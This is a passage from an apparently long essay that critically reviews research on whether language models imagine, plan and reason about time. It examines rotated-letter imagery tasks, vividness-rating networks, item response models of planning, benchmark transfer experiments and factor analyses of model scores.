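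A model might also guess from the letters alone. For example, circles above a "v" suggest an ice cream whatever their exact arrangement. A useful control would keep the letters and change the movements. If the D turns to the right instead of the left, the dome becomes a bowl, and "umbrella" is no longer a good answer. A model guessing only from the letters D and J would give the same answer both times.

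### Pictures or descriptions

The best models may work out the shape, but psychologists have long disagreed about what such success implies. On the pictorial view, a mental image is like a picture, with its parts laid out like those of the object. On the propositional view, it consists of statements about the parts and how they relate, like a verbal description. According to McCarty and Morales, most researchers now favour the pictorial view for most people.

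The umbrella example shows how a description could be enough. The D's straight edge can run from (0, 0) to (0, 2), with the furthest point of its curve at (1, 1). A quarter turn to the left moves every point (x, y) to (−y, x), so the straight edge runs from (0, 0) to (−2, 0) and the curve peaks above it at (−1, 1). The letter is now a dome with a flat base. The J adds a stem with a hook, and a reader can guess "umbrella" from the description "a dome on a hooked stem". A model can write all of this in its chain of thought.

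McCarty and Morales argue that the models probably solved the task through language. They point out that GPT-5's score rose from 2.04 with minimal reasoning to 3.35 with the most, and that o3 did worse when it generated an image at each step. Both findings are consistent with their account, but each has another possible explanation. A longer chain of thought might also help a model refine a picture-like representation. Image generators often make mistakes when they combine shapes, so a faulty image could have misled o3 regardless of how it normally solves the task.

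The question is harder because many of the models learned from images as well as text, so a model may know what a rotated D looks like from pictures even if it reasons about the rotation in words. McCarty and Morales consider this a separate possibility from reasoning based on text alone. They also discuss a distinction between imagining how an object looks and imagining where its parts are. A list of coordinates captures where the parts are without being a picture in any ordinary sense, and it may be all the task requires.

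Interventions on a model's activations, like those in the rhyme experiments, could help settle this. But they require an open model, and none of the open models in the study reached the human average.

Results from people also weaken the link between the task and pictures. Between 1% and 4% of people report having no mental images (aphantasia), yet they do almost as well as others on many imagery tasks. One of the 100 participants gave the lowest possible ratings on a questionnaire about the vividness of mental images and still had the fifth-highest score. Across the whole group, people who reported more vivid images didn't do better either (the correlation was −0.17 and not statistically significant).

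### Ratings of vividness

*Psychological Imagination Networks Show Cross-Population Centrality and Clustering Alignment in Humans* (Ranjan and Odegaard, 2025) also uses questionnaires of this kind, but seems to point the other way. It compares how people and language models rate the vividness of imagined scenes. One questionnaire has 32 items about eight scenes, such as a rising sun or a friend's face. Another has 21 items about seven kinds of experience, including smells, sounds and emotions. The human data are 2,743 sets of answers from Florida, Poland and London.

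Ranjan and Odegaard turned the answers into networks. Each item is a point, and a link between two points shows how strongly their ratings correlate after accounting for the other items. If people who imagine the colours of a sunrise vividly also tend to imagine its clouds vividly, those two items have a strong link. An item's expected influence is the sum of the strengths of its links, with negative links subtracted.

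The same items tended to be influential in different groups of people. The median correlation of expected influence between human groups was 0.66 for the questionnaire about scenes and 0.76 for the one about the senses. Between models and people, it was 0.13 and 0.09. The human networks also formed clusters that matched the seven senses closely and the eight scenes to some extent, whereas most of the models' networks formed a single cluster. Ranjan and Odegaard suggest that human ratings reflect memories built up through bodily experience, which training on text doesn't reproduce.

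The human medians overstate the agreement because some of the groups overlap. For example, one correlation, 0.999, is between all the Polish participants and a group that combines them with the Floridians. Correlations between groups with no members in common ranged from 0.43 to 0.71. These are still well above the typical result for models, though one version of Gemma 3 reached 0.55 with the Polish group.

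The way the researchers obtained the models' answers is a more serious problem. A single model can't supply hundreds of different people, so the researchers had each model play 200 characters at five levels of mental imagery. For four of these levels, the prompt described the character's ability, from no mental images to extremely vivid ones. The ratings followed these descriptions, averaging a total of 43 for characters without mental images and 141 for those with very vivid ones, on a scale from 32 to 160.

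Such a prompt raises or lowers the ratings of all items together. If most of the variation comes from this one instruction, nothing distinguishes the sunrise items from the railway station items, and they will probably form a single cluster. Ranjan and Odegaard selected 600 runs per model to bring the totals closer to the human range, but that doesn't remove the shared effect of the prompt. A fairer comparison would use only the runs without a description of imagery ability and check whether clusters appear.

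Even with a better design, the ratings would be weaker evidence than performance on a task. No fact about the sunrise makes a rating of 4 right and a rating of 2 wrong. A model can give a plausible number because it has read how people describe vivid images, whether or not it represents a sunrise in any other way. A tester can check an answer to the umbrella item against the shape, and can change the instructions to see whether the answer changes with them.

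The two studies are compatible. Ranjan and Odegaard tested only six open models from the Gemma 3 and Llama families, none of which were given the letter task. A model could also work out correctly what a shape looks like and still give vividness ratings that follow a different pattern from people's. People's vividness ratings didn't predict their scores on the letter task, so there is little reason to expect the two to be related in a model.

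## Do the tests measure the same capacity?

Two tests of imagination can be largely unrelated, and tests of planning, temporal reasoning and representation of absent things are even less alike. A language model may use one capacity for all three, several capacities, or only a collection of unrelated methods that happen to give right answers.

### The argument from people

The case for a single capacity runs like this:

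1. In people, remembering past events, imagining fictitious ones and thinking about the future depend on a shared system in the brain.
2. These activities share it because each requires a person to represent a situation that isn't in front of them.
3. Tests of planning, time and absence require the same of a language model.
4. A system that faces the same requirement in several tasks meets it in the same way each time.
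5. Therefore the tests measure one capacity in models too.

Brain scans support the claim about people. In 2007 Donna Rose Addis, Alana Wong and Daniel Schacter gave people in a scanner a cue word and asked them to remember a past event or imagine a future one. Brain activity in the two tasks differed somewhat while people were settling on an event, but overlapped widely once they were filling in the details.

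An overlap doesn't show that both activities need the same region, so studies of brain damage matter more. Also in 2007, Demis Hassabis, Eleanor Maguire and colleagues asked five people with amnesia to imagine everyday scenes, such as lying on a beach. All five had damage to the hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory. Four of them gave much poorer descriptions than healthy people, with fragments that didn't form a coherent place. The fifth did about as well as the healthy group. In 2010 Larry Squire and colleagues reported on six other patients with damage to the hippocampus, in one case extending well beyond it. They had trouble remembering recent events but could imagine future ones normally. The overlap in brain activity is well supported, but researchers still dispute whether imagining the future depends on the hippocampus.

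These studies also cover only some of the abilities tested in language models. The participants imagined scenes and personal events, but they didn't stack blocks or work out which of two invented events came first. If the process that remembering and imagining share is assembling a coherent scene, as the fragmented descriptions suggest, there is little reason to expect it to help with sorting dates.

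The inference from people to models is even weaker. Working out an order of events, finding a deleted line and sticking to a secret word all involve something absent, but that doesn't show that they require the same capacity.

Two models may do the same task differently, as Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B seem to when they write rhymes. If models can do one task by two different processes, passing several tasks doesn't guarantee that a model uses a single process for all of them. The human evidence is a reason to look for a shared capacity in models, but only results from models can show whether they have one.

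### Convergent and discriminant validity

To judge whether tests measure the same ability, psychologists usually check that their results agree with each other (convergent validity) and agree less with results from tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed checking both at once by measuring several abilities with several methods. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) adapts their approach to language models.

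For example, researchers could give many models a planning test and a test of temporal reasoning, each in multiple-choice and written-answer versions. The correlations in this table are invented. A correlation of 1 means two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relation.

| | Planning, multiple choice | Planning, written | Time, multiple choice | Time, written |
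|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning, multiple choice | 1 | | | |
| Planning, written | 0.80 | 1 | | |
| Time, multiple choice | 0.45 | 0.30 | 1 | |
| Time, written | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.78 | 1 |

The two planning tests correlate at 0.80 and the two time tests at 0.78, although their formats differ, so the tests show convergent validity. They also show discriminant validity, because planning tests correlate with time tests at only 0.28 to 0.45. These correlations are somewhat higher when the tests share a format (0.45 and 0.42) than when they don't (0.30 and 0.28), so format has a small effect of its own.

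If one capacity determined all the scores, all six correlations would be about 0.8. If the format mattered most, the two multiple-choice tests would correlate strongly and the two planning tests would not. A study that used only multiple-choice tests could easily mistake this effect of format for a shared ability.

Unreliable tests make correlations look weaker than they are. If two abilities have a true correlation of 0.9, but the tests have reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.7, the expected correlation between the scores is 0.9 × √(0.6 × 0.7) ≈ 0.58. A low correlation is therefore evidence of separate abilities only if each test gives stable results when repeated.

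### Is planning one ability or two?

Scores vary widely across the eight kinds of question in ACPBench Hard. Some kinds may be harder than others, or they may call on different abilities. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang and colleagues used item response theory to investigate this. It is a statistical method for estimating test-takers' abilities and questions' difficulties together from right and wrong answers. Their main comparison used 1,040 questions and 27 test-takers. Each of nine open models counted as three test-takers because it answered directly, with a chain of thought, and as an agent that could keep notes in files.

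In the simplest version, each test-taker has one ability θ and each question one difficulty b. The probability of a right answer is

p = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

If a model's ability equals a question's difficulty, the probability of a correct answer is 50%. The probability is 88% if ability is two units higher than difficulty, and 12% if it is two units lower. On this account, a model that improves becomes more likely to answer each question correctly.

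The version that Huang and colleagues prefer has two abilities and two difficulties:

p = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

A model now needs both abilities, and strength in one can't make up for weakness in the other. Suppose both difficulties are 0 and a model has θ₁ = 3 and θ₂ = −1. Its chance of a right answer is 95% × 27% ≈ 26%. Raising θ₁ to 5 increases this by only about one percentage point.

Three tasks were difficult mainly on the first dimension, which Huang and colleagues call operational reasoning: listing the possible actions, predicting the effects of an action and finding the first impossible step in a plan. Questions about what can never happen, or what must happen in every plan, were difficult mainly on the second, which they call structural enumeration. In their later analysis with 11 models, operational ability rose steeply with the logarithm of model size (coefficient 4.34), while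 structural ability hardly changed (0.07). A chain of thought raised operational ability by 1.81 and lowered structural ability by 0.39.

#### How strong is the evidence for two dimensions?

A model with more dimensions nearly always fits the data better, so Huang and colleagues used two criteria that penalise extra parameters:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of parameters, L measures how probable the observed answers are under the fitted model, and n is the sample size. Lower values of both criteria are better. The one-dimensional model has 1,089 parameters and the two-dimensional model has 2,178. Both criteria favour two dimensions in the published comparison.

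But the result for BIC depends on an unusually small n. For each model, BIC minus AIC equals k(ln n − 2), and the published values give n = 9. That is the number of different language models, but there were 27 test-takers and 28,080 answers. Recalculating BIC with these numbers reverses the result:

| Sample size n | BIC, one dimension | BIC, two dimensions | Favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 21,460 | 21,408 | two |
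| 27 | 22,656 | 23,801 | one |
| 28,080 | 30,221 | 38,931 | one |

BIC switches to favouring one dimension when n is above about 9.4. AIC, which doesn't use n, still favours two dimensions by 266 points. Both criteria count every parameter in full, even though the fitting method pulls most of the question difficulties towards the average for their type. This overstates how flexible the larger statistical models are, so the BIC reversal isn't good evidence for one dimension either.

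A more direct test is to predict answers that the researchers left out of the fitting. The one-dimensional model gave the actual outcomes a geometric mean probability of 70.0%, compared with 72.3% for two dimensions, 72.6% for three and 72.7% for four. Most of the gain comes from the second dimension, although four dimensions are best if judged on prediction alone. The researchers left out individual answers at random, so every language model and question also appeared in the data used for fitting. The result therefore doesn't show that the same two dimensions would describe other language models.

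Huang and colleagues also tried a version in which the two abilities can compensate for each other, σ(θ₁ + θ₂ − d), where d is the question's difficulty. It predicted hardly better than a one-dimensional model, and they infer that the abilities aren't interchangeable. But θ₁ + θ₂ is a single number for each test-taker, so this version is also one-dimensional. It can't distinguish a language model that is strong on the first ability and weak on the second from one with the opposite profile. A fair comparison would let each question give the two abilities different weights.

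A one-dimensional model could also let some questions depend on ability more strongly than others. If a chain of thought and greater size help a lot on questions about possible actions but only a little on questions about reachability, such a model might fit well without a second ability. Huang and colleagues didn't include this kind of model in their comparison.

#### What happens when the model gets the missing information

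An experiment gives better support to the idea that reachability is a separate difficulty. Huang and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-27B a complete list of the facts that can become true in each problem, and its score on reachability questions rose from 56.9% to 70.0%. Irrelevant text of the same length had no effect, and a false list lowered the score sharply. When the model had to write a program to work out the list, it scored only 35.4%, mostly because the program described the problem wrongly.

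This shows that producing the list is a large part of the difficulty. Landmark and action-reachability questions may not depend on the same ability. With the extra information, the landmark score went from 53.8% to 52.3%, and the action-reachability score from 6.9% to 10.0%. If all three kinds of question were hard for the same reason, we would expect this help to improve all three.

The answer format also affects scores. Averaged over the tested models and conditions, accuracy on landmarks was 24.5% when models had to supply an answer and 76.9% when they chose from four options. For finding the first impossible step, the scores were 45.5% and 49.2%. Guessing explains some, but not most, of the high multiple-choice score on landmarks. Listing the possible actions, a task that belongs mainly to the first dimension, showed as large a gap between formats as the structural questions did. Some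 of what looks like a second planning ability may therefore be the ability to find candidate answers, which many tests unrelated to planning also require.

### Training on one time test and taking another

Benchmarks of temporal reasoning often separate arithmetic, such as calculating dates, from semantics, such as putting events in order. Abbood and colleagues, in *Keeping Time vs. Understanding Time*, tested this division by training models instead of correlating their scores. If two sets of arithmetic questions require the same ability, training on one set should improve performance on the other.

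They used both parts of Test of Time and divided TRAM in the same way. They then trained six models with 3 to 12 billion parameters on each part separately, rewarding right answers. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Trained on | TRAM, arithmetic | TRAM, semantics | Test of Time, arithmetic | Test of Time, semantics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAM, arithmetic | +23.1 | +11.1 | +0.8 | +0.9 |
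| TRAM, semantics | +3.4 | +15.2 | −0.7 | +1.1 |
| Test of Time, arithmetic | −3.2 | −2.9 | +7.6 | +1.4 |
| Test of Time, semantics | −1.0 | 0.0 | +1.0 | +6.8 |

Models improved by 6.8 to 23.1 points on the kind of questions they were trained on, but their scores on the corresponding part of the other benchmark changed by between −3.2 and +1.1 points. The largest transfer, from arithmetic to semantics within TRAM, came mostly from learning the required answer format. Both parts use the same multiple-choice template.

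This result counts against the two supposed abilities, but it doesn't prove that they don't exist. Format may also explain part of the improvement on the practised questions. On TRAM's semantic questions, one model started at 10%, which is worse than guessing, so it must often have given answers that the scoring program couldn't read. The average gain on these questions was 15.2 points, but the median was only 5.0. A model that mainly learned how to present its answers would have learned little about time that could help it on another test.

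Small models may also learn narrow habits from training that would teach larger models a general method. Abbood and colleagues trained one 32-billion-parameter model on TRAM's arithmetic questions. It gained 3.9 points on those questions, 3.7 on the arithmetic part of Test of Time and 1.9 on the semantic part. The similar arithmetic gains are consistent with transfer between the two tests, but one model can't establish a pattern.

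Finally, failed transfer reflects what a model learned during training, not what it could already do. Someone who practises one author's crosswords may get used to that author's tricks and do no better on other crosswords, even though they use the same vocabulary for both. Similarly, a model could already use the same method on both time tests, but training on one might only improve how it handles that test.

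Abbood and colleagues also trained models to give wrong answers. This lowered accuracy on Test of Time's arithmetic questions by 26.0 points, on its semantic questions by 12.3, and on the two parts of TRAM by 10.1 and 6.0. The declines spread further than the improvements had. The training may have impaired a process that all four sets of questions need, or it may have taught the models to give wrong answers in general. A control with questions unrelated to time would help distinguish these explanations.

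#### Does knowledge explain the scores?

GPT-4o rated each question from 0 to 5 on how much it required each of 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge. The ratings did not separate arithmetic questions from semantic ones. In Test of Time, 679 semantic questions were rated at least 3 for quantitative demand, compared with 41 arithmetic questions.

Abbood and colleagues then trained models on questions selected for their quantitative or logical demands, but the largest gains were usually on questions that mainly demanded knowledge or verbal comprehension. In another experiment, training on mathematics and logic problems unrelated to time raised the models' estimated quantitative and logical abilities, but their average accuracy on temporal questions barely changed (−0.06 points). They conclude that current tests largely reward models for remembering how time typically works.

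Mathematics training failed, which is decent evidence that calculation and logic weren't the main obstacles for these models. The positive claim about knowledge is less secure because it depends on which model rates the questions. GPT-4o gave the questions an average rating of 1.96 for everyday knowledge, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite gave them 0.36. With Gemini's ratings, the largest gains shifted mostly to knowledge of the social sciences, though quantitative and logical ability still improved little.

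A model can also score better on knowledge-heavy questions without knowing more. Rewarding it for right answers is unlikely to have taught it much history, but may have taught it to read the passages more carefully or to write answers that the scoring program accepts. Remembered facts can't explain success on the semantic part of Test of Time, because the facts there are invented. Knowledge probably matters a great deal in many tests of temporal reasoning, but not equally in all.

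### One factor across many benchmarks

Scores on very different benchmarks are closely related, which may seem surprising if planning and temporal reasoning each divide into smaller abilities. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks and found that a single factor explained 75% of the variance.

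Factor analysis looks for unobserved variables that would account for the correlations between scores. With one factor g, the score on test j is

xⱼ = λⱼg + eⱼ

where λⱼ, the loading, says how closely the test follows the factor, and eⱼ is everything specific to that test. On standardised scores, two tests should correlate at the product of their loadings. If each had a loading of 0.87, the factor would explain 0.87² ≈ 75% of the variance in each test, and any two tests would correlate at about 0.75. The actual loadings were all above 0.76.

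These were general benchmarks, so the result doesn't directly concern planning, time or absence. Haznitrama and colleagues also adapted three tests that neuropsychologists use. In one, a model searches numbered boxes for hidden tokens and should avoid reopening boxes it has found empty. This task resembles entity tracking. The average score on the three tests correlated at 0.86 with the average on 11 general benchmarks.

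But agreement was much weaker between the box search and a long reading test, the comparison that mattered most for convergent validity. The researchers had matched these tests because both require a model to keep track of information, yet their scores correlated at only 0.43. With ten models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.27 to 0.83, so the two tests might measure nearly the same thing or nothing in common.

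Desai and colleagues gave 53 models a larger set of 56 benchmarks and analysed 48 of the benchmarks, including safety tests. The capability benchmarks fell into four groups: reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarisation. Apart from summarisation, tests from different groups often correlated as strongly as tests from the same group. A test meant to measure reasoning therefore ranked models in much the same order as one meant to measure knowledge.

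They checked this with individual answers, comparing an item response model with one shared ability for two benchmarks against one with a separate ability for each. They scored each statistical model by the chance that it gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Using separate abilities raised this score by 0.011 on average for a reasoning test paired with a knowledge test, and by 0.016 for two reasoning tests. By this measure, the reasoning tests differed from each other at least as much as from the knowledge tests.

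The method can detect a clear difference between tests. Some safety tests measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, and others measure whether it also refuses harmless ones. For pairs with one test of each kind, assuming separate abilities improved the prediction by 0.062, and models that did well on the first kind tended to do badly on the second.

Across tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared format predicted higher correlations about twice as strongly as a shared concept did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When Desai and colleagues classified format only by whether a test used a language model as judge, format had a coefficient of 0.526 and a shared concept no longer predicted higher correlations. A game of Hangman, a list of missing lines and a plan in PDDL differ in format as much as in the ability they are meant to test, so a low correlation between them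 would be hard to interpret without versions of each test in other formats.

A test's name isn't a reliable guide to what it measures either. In one item from BBQ, a test of social bias, the model is told that Maria and John often go to the gym together and has to answer who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. Model rankings on BBQ's accuracy score correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning tests than with rankings on other bias tests. An item like this may measure whether a model can detect missing information as much as whether it is biased.

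### Why good models tend to be good at everything

Scores for planning and for detecting missing lines can rise together across language models even if the tests measure different capacities. Developers make newer models larger and train them on more data with more computation, which may improve each ability separately. Similarly, among children of different ages, those with bigger feet usually have bigger vocabularies because both grow with age, though neither affects the other.

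Suppose that training scale explains 75% of the variance in each of two test scores, and that the other influences on one score are unrelated to those on the other. Each score then correlates with scale at √0.75 ≈ 0.87, and the scores correlate with each other at 0.87 × 0.87 ≈ 0.75. A factor analysis of many such tests would produce one strong factor, even if each test depended on a different process.

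Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that factors extracted from benchmark results often stand in for model size. He fitted public leaderboard results with a statistical model in which size influences capabilities, and capabilities influence scores with some measurement error. A dominant factor that appeared in the ordinary analysis did not appear in this one. Huang and colleagues' first planning dimension rises steeply with size, so it may also partly reflect a general improvement in larger models.

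One remedy is to calculate how far two scores correlate among models of the same scale. If each score correlates with scale at r₁ and r₂, and the scores correlate with each other at r, the adjusted correlation is

(r − r₁r₂) / √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

In the example, r equals r₁r₂, so the adjusted correlation is zero. If r were 0.85, the adjusted correlation would be (0.85 − 0.75) / 0.25 = 0.4, which would suggest that the tests share something besides scale.

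But adjusting for scale can also hide a shared capacity. Larger models might do better at both planning and the boxes task because they are better at keeping track of a changing situation. If so, removing the effect of scale would remove most of the evidence for that shared capacity. Correlations alone, adjusted or not, can't show whether the tests measure the same capacity.

### What would settle it

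None of these studies, or of those behind the individual tests, ran all three families of tests on the same models. In separate studies, DeepSeek-R1 solved far more of the planning competition tasks than GPT-4.1, but GPT-4.1 scored much higher on AbsenceBench. If one capacity determined both scores, the same model should have done better on both. The obvious explanation is that DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning helped much more with planning. Comparing two models on two very different formats can't show that the abilities are separate, but the results are hard to explain with a single capacity.

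A better study would give every test to the same models, with the same limit on reasoning, and measure each ability in at least two formats. It would need several tests of absence, because finding a deleted line and keeping a secret word may have little in common. Researchers would repeat each test to measure its reliability, and they would need many models. With 100 independent models, the confidence interval around a correlation of 0.43 would shrink to between 0.26 and 0.58, though models from the same developer are not really independent.

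The decisive part would be to change one ability and watch the others. Researchers could train a model on planning and then test it on time and absence in formats that it hasn't practised. A second copy would get the same amount of training on an unrelated task, to reveal any general benefit. In open models, they could also disable the internal components that planning depends on, then check whether the other scores fall while an unrelated skill, such as translation, survives. The main possibilities predict different results:

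| Observation | One shared capacity | Separate abilities | Shared format only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores correlate across abilities and formats among models of similar scale | yes | no | no |
| Training on planning improves time and absence in a new format | yes | no | no |
| Training on planning improves time and absence only in the practised format | no | no | yes |
| Disabling what planning depends on lowers all three scores but not translation | yes | no | no |

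The results might also fall between these columns. Long plans and the boxes task both require keeping a record of a changing situation, while finding a missing line of poetry requires comparing two fixed texts. If training on plans helped with the boxes but not with the poem, the shared capacity would be keeping that record rather than representing absent things in general. In reasoning models, much of the record is in the chain of thought, where researchers can change it without access to the model's activations. They could alter one line, such as the position of a block or the contents of a box, and see whether the model's later steps follow the change in both tasks.
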